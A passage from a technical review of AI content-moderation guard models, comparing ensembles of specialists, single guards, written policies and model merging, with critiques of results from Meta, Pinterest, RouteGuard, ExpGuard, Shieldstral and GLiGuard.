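Meta compared the bandit with WPIE in August 2021, over about 2.1 million review jobs in more than a dozen markets. It measured "integrity value", which multiplies a violation's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant. With the same number of reviewers, the bandit achieved 13% more integrity value (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Meta estimated that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of human review a year to match it.

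This is probably the closest thing to a test of specialists against a generalist on a large platform's live traffic. But given the lower end of the interval, the true gain could be very small. Besides using specialists, the bandit recalibrated continually and explored uncertain cases, which WPIE did not. Giving WPIE's own score the same recalibration and exploration would have shown how much the specialists contributed. Integrity value measures how well Meta used its reviewers' time, so a 13% gain does not mean the system detected 13% more violations.

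As described earlier, Meta's specialist models did worse than a single model when each specialist had a fixed share of the reviewers. Once the specialists' scores were on a common scale, they were part of a system that beat the same model. How a team combines its models may matter as much as whether it has specialists.

### Labels only for the posts that someone reviews

AEGIS assumes that the oracle labels every message in the adaptation rounds. On a platform, reviewers mostly see posts that some model has already flagged, and this can make the worse guard look better.

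Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are unsafe. Guard A catches 70 of them and raises 10 false alarms, for 40 errors in all. Guard B catches 90 and raises 20 false alarms, for 30 errors. Reviewers examine only the 80 posts that A flagged. B misses 6 of the 70 unsafe posts in this group and wrongly flags 6 of the 10 safe ones.

| | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 posts that A flagged | 10 | 12 |
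| The other 920 posts | 30 | 18 |
| All posts | 40 | 30 |

On the reviewed posts, A appears better because its 30 missed violations never reach a reviewer. More reviews of the same kind would only make the system more confident in the wrong guard. If reviewers also checked a random tenth of the other posts and counted each error they found there ten times, the error totals would be correct on average.

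*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. Each day it samples posts at random, favouring those with many views or high risk scores, and weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. A language model labels the sample. Pinterest uses the results to estimate how much violating content people see, but an operator could use the same sample to compare guards.

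User reports are a cheaper but misleading source of feedback. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating posts. People leave many harms unreported, and those who look for violating content have no reason to report it. An ensemble that learned from reports alone would come to rely most on whichever guard best predicted reports.

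Meta's uncertainty bonus partly addresses the problem by sending some doubtful posts to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that this isn't enough, because the bonus raises a post's own predicted harm but doesn't account for how the reviewer's label would improve decisions about later posts. For example, reviewing one post that uses a new slang term might prevent little harm by itself, but the label could resolve the classifier's uncertainty about thousands of later posts.

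Their algorithm adds a special queue for such informative posts. Reviewers take these posts first, but the queue never holds more than one, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' time. For other posts, the algorithm weighs the harm a review would prevent against the delay it would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Delay also slows learning, because the classifier can't learn from a post until a reviewer labels it. In simulations, the algorithm did better than a method that relied on optimistic estimates alone. Lykouris and Weng have not tested it on a platform.

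### Rare harms need many labels

Learning would be slower on real traffic than in the example of two experts with error rates of 20% and 30%. If 3% of messages are unsafe, and two guards have the same false-alarm rate but recalls of 80% and 90%, their error rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points. At a learning rate of 0.05, the better guard would need about 30,000 labelled messages to gain 99% of the weight, compared with about 900 in the earlier example.

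If the guard with higher recall also wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of safe messages, it would make more errors in total, and the algorithm would favour the other guard. An operator who cares more about missed threats has to weight misses more heavily than false alarms in the loss.

Sampling risky posts more often, as Pinterest does, reduces the number of labels needed. Language models can also make each label cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that using one cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% and the time by a factor of about 15, with an F1 within 0.5% of human reviewers'. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the expert-labelled examples that the company uses to check such labels. Without this check, a labelling model that makes the same systematic mistakes as a guard would mark those mistakes as correct, and the system would reward the guard for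 them. Random labelling mistakes do less damage. They narrow the measured gap between two guards, so the system learns more slowly but still finds the better one.

A limited label budget also weakens the guarantee. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) combines several automatic raters of chatbot answers and asks a person for the correct rating only some of the time. Its bound on regret grows with the length of the stream to the power of 2/3, compared with the square root of the length for full feedback. On a stream 100 times as long, the bound is about 22 times as high instead of 10.

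### Giving rules, not models, a track record

Feedback can also improve a single guard. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guard's weights unchanged and turns reported mistakes into short written rules. When a new case resembles one that led to a rule, the system adds that rule to the guard's prompt.

LiSA estimates how far to trust each rule, much as AEGIS does with each expert. It counts how often the rule has been right and wrong, then scores it at the lower end of the plausible range for its reliability. If it used the 10th percentile, a rule that had been right in its only case would score 32%, and one that had been right in all 20 of its cases would score 90%, even though both have a 100% success rate. LiSA passes general rules to the guard only if they score high enough, but it skips this check for narrower rules, which cover situations where similar cases have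 different correct answers.

Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. After each day, the system received corrections for the cases it got wrong. The scores below are average F1 on separate test cases, with a small Gemini model as the guard.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard without feedback | 81.8 | 81.8 |
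| Synapse (retrieves similar past cases) | 89.1 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank (general rules, no check on evidence) | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 91.7 |

With accurate reports, the check on evidence added only 0.3 points to LiSA's score. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, removing the check lowered the score from 91.7 to 85.4. The simulation was easier than real moderation because every mistake led to a report and the wrong reports were random. A group of users who agreed to report the same harmless behaviour would produce consistent evidence for a bad rule, and LiSA could end up applying it.

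LiSA's caution is the opposite of Meta's bonus for uncertain models, but both make sense because mistakes have different consequences in the two systems. At Meta, trusting the wrong model sends a harmless post to a human reviewer, who keeps it up. In LiSA, a bad rule can change the guard's decision without anyone checking it. An operator who lets an ensemble block messages automatically should therefore give a new specialist little weight until it has a track record, and could run it alongside the others in the meantime to build one.

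### What platforms have reported since 2025

Large platforms still use every kind of arrangement, and usually compare a new system with the one it replaced. Roblox (2025) says it filters 6.1 billion chat messages a day with many models, each built for a particular type of violation. One looks only for personal information and handles up to 370,000 requests per second. Roblox uses feedback to retrain these models, adding examples from successful appeals and abuse reports to the training data. Because retraining takes time, it was also exploring ways to turn user reports into rules automatically.

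By March 2026, Roblox had added a system that evaluates chat, avatars' behaviour and the surrounding scene together, according to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026). It was shutting down about 5,000 game servers a day. Some violations are visible only when these are considered together, so separate text and image models could each miss them.

Two Chinese companies have tested different designs on video. The short-video platform Kuaishou uses a single 7-billion-parameter model to check about 600,000 videos a day, and *VLM as Policy* (2025) reports that it significantly reduced the rate of user reports in a live test. Given Pinterest's finding about reports, this is only partial evidence that the amount of harmful content fell. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts method at Tencent, tested on past data from a video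 platform, raised the share of content handled without human review by 15.3% over the existing algorithm. That share measures how often the model is confident, so the increase is an improvement only if the model's accuracy held up.

*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports a live test of a cascade on 12 kinds of violation. A small router cleared 97.5% of videos, and a larger model ranked the rest. Moderation actions rose by 41%, and adding the larger model improved precision by 19%. The system can't learn from violations that the router wrongly clears unless someone samples the cleared videos.

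Meta has also adopted newer models since the 2022 system. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how its researchers turned general-purpose models into specialised classifiers for three moderation tasks. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual switch to more advanced AI and gives early results for separate policy areas. A system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta compared these systems with people and existing methods, so the results do not show whether one model trained on every policy would have done as well.

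## Adding a new threat: a new specialist, more training or a written policy

Meta's latest moderation systems each handle a separate policy area, which should let the company add an area without changing the others. Similarly, an operator with a team of specialists can add one for a new threat and leave the rest unchanged. An operator with a single guard can train it further or, if the guard reads its rules from the prompt, write a new rule. The table shows what each method needs in principle.

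| | New specialist | More training for one guard | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Examples of the new harm, plus a sample of old data for the router | Examples of the new harm, plus old data | None to start, but some for testing |
| Retraining | A small specialist and the router | The whole guard | None |
| Old categories to recheck | All, because the router changed | All, because the guard changed | All, if the model reads the old and new rules together |
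| Extra cost per message | Very little, but more memory | None | A longer prompt or another call |

### How new training can erase old abilities

Training a guard on a new threat can make it worse at recognising old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an operator might take a guard that already recognises harassment and train it on 1,000 requests for malware. "Harassment" is never the right answer in the new examples, so the guard becomes less likely to output that label and may stop using it altogether. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old training data into the new. An operator who downloaded a finished guard may not have the old data, though, because developers often don't release it.

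Training a separate specialist leaves the old specialists' weights unchanged, so they don't forget what they learned. The router still has to be trained to use the new specialist, which can make it worse at routing content to the old ones.

### RouteGuard's expansion test

Mo and colleagues tested this by adding RouteGuard's five domains one at a time, in the order agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. For each domain, they trained a new 0.6-billion-parameter specialist, left the earlier ones unchanged, and then updated the router on 20% of the data from all the domains so far. By the last round, that 20% would be about 4,100 conversations, judging by the size of GuardZoo's training set. For comparison, they fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models of three sizes on each new domain in turn.

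The single guards became worse at naming harms as new domains arrived, while RouteGuard kept its performance better. But the paper describes replay only for RouteGuard, whose router practised on old domains in every round. The single guards apparently trained only on the newest domain, so the difference may come from replay rather than from specialists. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a sample of old data. The paper lacks a control in which a single guard trains on each new domain together with the same 20% sample of old data.

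RouteGuard's router is some evidence that this control would do well. It is a single model from the same family as the single guards, and it learned the five domains in sequence. It must have retained the earlier domains reasonably well, because the specialists can only label messages the router sends them. However, a single guard would have to retain 15 categories rather than five domains.

Another option is to retrain a single guard on all the data whenever a new domain is added. Mo and colleagues consider this too expensive, but GuardZoo's full training set has only about 20,600 conversations. Single guards trained on all of it classified harms almost as well as RouteGuard on familiar data. The expense would matter much more for a guard like Shieldstral, whose training set is about 2,600 times as large.

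The order of the domains also made the test easier. Agent safety, the domain least like Qwen3Guard's original policy, came first, before the team had any other specialists. Most of the later domains contain harms that Qwen3Guard already covered, such as violence and hate speech. Adding agent safety last would better represent adding a new threat to an established system.

### What an operator still has to recheck

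The team may perform worse on old harms even if the old specialists are unchanged. Suppose an update lowers the router's recall for physical harm from 90% to 85%. If the specialist catches 95% of the unsafe messages it receives, the team's recall falls from 85.5% to 80.8%, so the operator has to retest the router on every old domain. The old specialists may also mislabel the new harm if the router sends it to them, because they had no examples of it in training.

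Adding a specialist hardly changes the compute needed to run the system, because only messages that the router flags can reach the new model. Memory is a bigger concern, since ten more specialists of this size would add 6 billion parameters.

A new threat rarely comes with many carefully checked labels, but a small classifier may not need them. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports tests of a 395-million-parameter classifier trained on partly corrupted labels. Its F1 fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels that were wrong, and was still 80.6 at 30%. The classifier also learned most of what it needed from a small part of the data. These tests covered ordinary safety datasets, so a specialist for an unfamiliar threat might be more sensitive to bad labels.

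### One guard can learn new material without forgetting

A single guard can learn to judge new kinds of input without losing much of its earlier ability. *UniGuard* (2026) starts from the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model as RouteGuard's specialists and trains it on new kinds of input, including logs of AI agents' actions. The guard's ability to classify ordinary prompts and responses did not drop substantially. The training aimed to make the guard represent different kinds of input in a common way. If the training data included ordinary prompts and responses, those examples would have served as replay.

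ExpGuard, the guard with extra training in finance, medicine and law, provides more detailed evidence. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests about them. They also generated harmless questions from Wikipedia articles, so that the guard would not learn to flag every technical term. The training set had 19,907 examples from the three fields and 36,746 general ones. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters on the combined set, then repeated the training without the specialised examples.

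| F1 | Three fields, prompts | Three fields, responses | Public tests, prompts | Public tests, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| ExpGuard without specialised data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |

The specialised data raised F1 on prompts from the three fields by 8 points, and both averages on the public tests rose by 0.6 points. So one guard learned three new fields without visible loss on familiar material, as one would expect when all the general data stay in the training set.

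ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 15.3 points on responses, but it still leads by 14.6 points without the specialised data. This may be because ExpGuard learned the style of the two chatbots that Choi and colleagues used to write responses for both the training and test sets. ExpGuard's lead over the defensive version of NVIDIA's AEGIS guard, which scored 87.2 on responses, is only 5.5 points.

The test questions are new but came from the same process as the training set. Experts checked only the financial part, where they agreed closely with the labels from three language models (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses). Some medical labels are debatable. In one example from the labelling process, someone asks how to apply pressure to the wrist in Durkan's test, a standard check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the models labelled this harmful as "unqualified professional advice",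 and the third labelled it harmless. A guard with a more permissive policy would lose points on such questions even if it made no medical error.

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard with 270 extra jailbreak prompts about the three fields. This version detected more jailbreaks than any other guard they tested. The extra prompts were made with one of the four attack methods in the test, so the guard had already trained on that method. The result still shows that a few hundred examples can improve a guard's defence against a new jailbreak method.

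None of these experiments included separate specialists for finance, medicine and law. They show that one guard model can be extended to new fields, but a team of specialists might have done better or worse.

### Shared training and merged guards

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at the company DynamoAI compared separate guards with a shared one in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025). They trained a small classifier for each task on up to 5,000 examples. They also trained a shared classifier on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, with a description of the policy in each input. They then tuned the shared classifier for each task, using fewer than 1,000 examples in the best versions. Finally, they searched for ways to merge the two kinds of classifier.

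| Average F1 | Seven public datasets | Four company test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Shared classifier, tuned for each task | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Merged classifiers | 90.8 | 89.5 |

(The paper gives 87.3 for the separate classifiers on the company's tests, but their four individual scores average 86.2.)

The shared classifier did better on average, but the separate ones did better on BeaverTails and on the company's prompt-injection test. Its advantage may come from the million extra examples, since the separate classifiers had no such training. O'Neill and colleagues could have isolated the effect of sharing by giving each separate classifier as much extra data about its own task.

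The absolute scores should also be treated with caution. The shared classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 97, well above the roughly 80 that much larger guards achieve, but only 57 with a different base model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a team's specialists need fewer examples for each new task when they start from a model with broad training in moderation.

Merging combines finished guards without further training. If two guards started from the same base model, a developer can calculate how fine-tuning changed each one's weights, then add a blend of the changes to the base:

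merged weights = base weights + share A × (guard A − base) + share B × (guard B − base)

*HM3* (Hackmann, 2024) merged guards that had different labels. One classifier had two labels for jailbreaks and another had three for hate speech, so Hackmann gave each of them five outputs before merging, filling the missing ones with zeros. The merged model gives a separate set of probabilities for each task.

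| Average F1 | Separate models | Plain average of weights | Best merge from 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and hate speech | 76.8 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Phishing and sentiment | 93.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 |

Merging improved the first pair and damaged the second, although the search recovered most of the loss. The improvement may have little to do with combining two guards, because the hate speech classifier also got better when Hackmann merged it with itself, which discards part of what it learned in fine-tuning. That classifier was the weaker of the two models and may have overfit its training data.

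Merging reduced running time by up to 44%, because one model replaced two. But adding a threat by merging changes the weights used for all the old tasks, so the operator has to recheck everything each time. The search also needs labelled examples of every task.

### Guards that read the rules

Training a guard model on written policies can prepare it to apply rules written after its training. gpt-oss-safeguard was trained this way, and it reasons about the operator's policy before labeling content.

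OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to be right under several policies at once. The larger model managed this 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, gpt-5-thinking 43.2% and OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. Training in applying policies had raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%.

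These scores understate accuracy on each policy, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, or about 93% with ten policies. But an operator who keeps adding rules to one prompt should expect more texts with at least one wrong label.

A model that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, also does not necessarily do better on familiar harms. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples, including violence, hate speech and self-harm. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84.0%, ahead of the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. Recall does not count false alarms, so this result does not show that Qwen3Guard is better overall.

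### Turning every dataset into yes-or-no questions

Shieldstral answers one question at a time and gives no reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe its input as an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model computes a raw score for "yes" and another for "no", which the system converts into a number between 0 and 1:

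safety score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

A score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation by default.

This format lets the developers combine datasets whose labels don't match. A dataset with categories can provide a question about each category, while one that only labels texts safe or unsafe can provide the question "Is this content harmful?" Because the datasets also differ in strictness, Calvi and colleagues use the instruction to tell the model to be strict in examples from jailbreak datasets and lenient in examples from datasets about response quality.

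If two datasets label mild insults differently, Shieldstral can learn that the answer depends on the instruction. This may reduce task interference without splitting the work among several models, though Calvi and colleagues did not measure interference directly.

The training set has about 54.1 million examples, and many reuse the same text with a different question. For example, a message urging someone to burn down a house while people are asleep is a "yes" for encouraging violence and a "no" for an unrelated category. For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that they violated one category but not a closely related one. A model can't answer these questions correctly just by recognizing that a text is harmful.

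### How well Shieldstral handles new categories

To test adaptation, Calvi and colleagues wrote a second taxonomy with different category names and boundaries. It has 52 narrow categories inside 38 broader ones, with one question for each of the 90. Most of the difficulty comes from pairs of similar texts. For example, a question about physical violence may be paired with one text that describes an assault and another that describes a kidnapping, and only the first should get a "yes".

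Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, had an F1 of 91.3 on this test, compared with 94.1 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has 20 billion parameters. The two tied at 84.9 on ordinary text benchmarks. Shieldstral needs to generate only one word.

A separate validation set shows how each stage of training contributed. The last row is calculated from the untrained model's score. That model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer must be "yes" for the other 62.2%.

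| Version | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Public data only | 62.7 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public and generated data | 77.6 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Final merged model | 86.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| Always answering "yes" | 62.2 | 100.0 | 76.7 |

Calvi and colleagues take the model's score of 61.1 after training on public data alone as evidence that it generalises to unseen policies, but always answering "yes" would have scored higher, with almost the same accuracy. When the model did flag something, it was usually right (90.8% precision), so it had learned something useful. It became reliable only after training on generated examples of fine distinctions.

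The test is also better evidence of how Shieldstral handles new rules than of how it handles new threats. No narrow category in the test exactly matches one in training, but ten of the 12 broadest categories have a rough counterpart there, so Shieldstral had already been trained on most of these harms under other names. A harm with no counterpart in training could be much harder.

Shieldstral also showed mild forgetting during development. Adding the generated data lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0, a more ordinary benchmark, from 88.5 to 87.1. Calvi and colleagues then merged the version trained with that data, the version trained only on public data and a little of the general-purpose Mistral model. The result scored 88.0 on Aegis 2.0 and did better on the new taxonomy than any of the versions merged into it. Merging worked well here, probably because the versions came from the same base model and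 had learned nearly the same task.

### The price of one question per rule

An operator can add a rule to Shieldstral by writing a question, but each question requires another call, so a platform with 50 labels would need 50 calls per post. Majumdar and colleagues asked ten questions about each Bluesky post, which took ten calls, each with the full policy.

The operator can reduce this computation by reusing part of it. The instruction and question come before the post in the prompt and stay the same across posts, so the system can process them once and store the result. It still has to process the post separately for each question, because the model processes text from left to right and the question affects how it processes what follows. Ten questions about a long document would therefore take about ten times as much computation as one, even with perfect reuse.

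The system could make fewer calls by asking one broad question about every message and the ten specific ones only if the answer is "yes". If 5% of messages got a "yes", the average message would need 1.5 calls. But the broad question would have the same weakness as RouteGuard's null route, because a "no" would prevent the system from asking about the new threat.

gpt-oss-safeguard can read many rules in one call, but it generates reasoning before its answer. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* puts the cost of this approach at about 100 times the running time of its small classifier. The comparison used a different reasoning guard, so the ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard could be higher or lower.

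### Many labels in a single pass

A small encoder, which reads a whole text at once and outputs scores instead of words, can check many categories together. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input lists the tasks and possible labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to judge. The encoder processes all of this together, so the result at each marker depends on both the label and the text, and a small network turns that result into a score. In one pass, the model gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and identifies any of 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak methods. In the same pass, it can also detect whether a chatbot's response is a refusal.

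GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six larger guards. On four sets of responses, it scored 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best. It was weaker on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, scoring 69.0 when the best guard on that dataset scored 81.0.

For short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took 85 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Part of the gap between GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard may reflect how the researchers ran Qwen3Guard. In the same tests, its 4-billion-parameter version was no faster than the larger one for short texts and processed only about two texts per second however many it received at once, which suggests inefficient software.

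Zaratiana and colleagues also measured what happens when more kinds of flag can mark a prompt as unsafe. This matters for any team that uses the union rule, because each new specialist adds another way to block a message.

| Flags that count | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | HarmBench, F1 | Average of five tests, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe verdict only | 73.0 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Verdict or any harm category | 69.0 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
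| Verdict, harm category or jailbreak method | 66.9 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

Extra flags improved results on HarmBench, which is full of clearly harmful prompts, and worsened them on OpenAI Moderation, where most samples are safe. Safe messages make up an even larger share of real traffic, so an operator who adds a specialist should measure both how many new threats it catches and how many false alarms it adds on ordinary messages.

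GLiGuard reads its labels from the input, so adding a new one would take only a few more words and no extra call. It is unclear whether the model would apply the new label correctly, because it trained on a fixed set of categories and Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests with other taxonomies to future work. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which describes a different family of small encoders also called GLiGuard, reports that even on familiar tasks, larger guards still do better with chatbot responses and languages other than English.

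### A comparison that kept the policy fixed

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers both guards with built-in rules and guards that take a written policy as input. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each guard on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

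Artificial Analysis wrote one broad safety policy, in slightly different forms, for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, and used it on every dataset. The comparison is therefore fair for an operator who wants a general-purpose filter, but it does not show how well the guards adapt to a new policy. The policy also differs from the rules used to label the datasets. For example, it has no general rule against rude language, so a guard that followed it perfectly would probably still lose points on ToxicChat.

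The headline score weights the three datasets equally, so the 450 XSTest prompts count as much as the 5,083 from ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis measured speed with one request at a time, which favours guards that answer quickly over those that handle many requests at once efficiently. It says future benchmarks should test whether a guard can follow a policy supplied at run time. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark designed to test this.

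### Which method suits which change

When the rules change but the harms are familiar, a written policy is the best choice. It needs no new training data, and both gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral did well on categories with unfamiliar boundaries. But it requires a guard that has learned to follow many different policies, and Llama Guard's weak results on Bluesky suggest that Llama Guard had not.

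A written policy is also the only one of the three methods available on the day a new threat appears, before anyone has collected examples. The evidence that it will work on new threats is weaker, because Shieldstral's test mostly reused known harms. The operator should check a sample of the guard's decisions by hand and keep the labels. These can later train a conventional classifier, which costs much less to run on every message and may be more accurate.

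Further training of a single guard model is the option best supported by the evidence when a known harm appears in unfamiliar language, such as fraud described in financial jargon. ExpGuard improved by 8 points on specialised prompts and did no worse on general ones. The operator needs the old training data, or at least a good sample of it, to prevent forgetting.

More training also suits new ways of disguising harmful requests, such as a jailbreak method that works for every kind of harm. A single guard can learn the method once, while a team's router and several of its specialists might all have to learn it.

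A new specialist makes most sense when the threat differs from everything the existing guard covers and the operator has some labelled examples of it. Agent safety fits this description, and it was the domain where RouteGuard's small specialist had its largest lead over a single guard of the same size. A specialist is also useful when the operator can't retrain the main guard or doesn't have its old training data. The operator could then run the specialist on every message without a router, which would take more computation but would not risk any of the guard's existing abilities.
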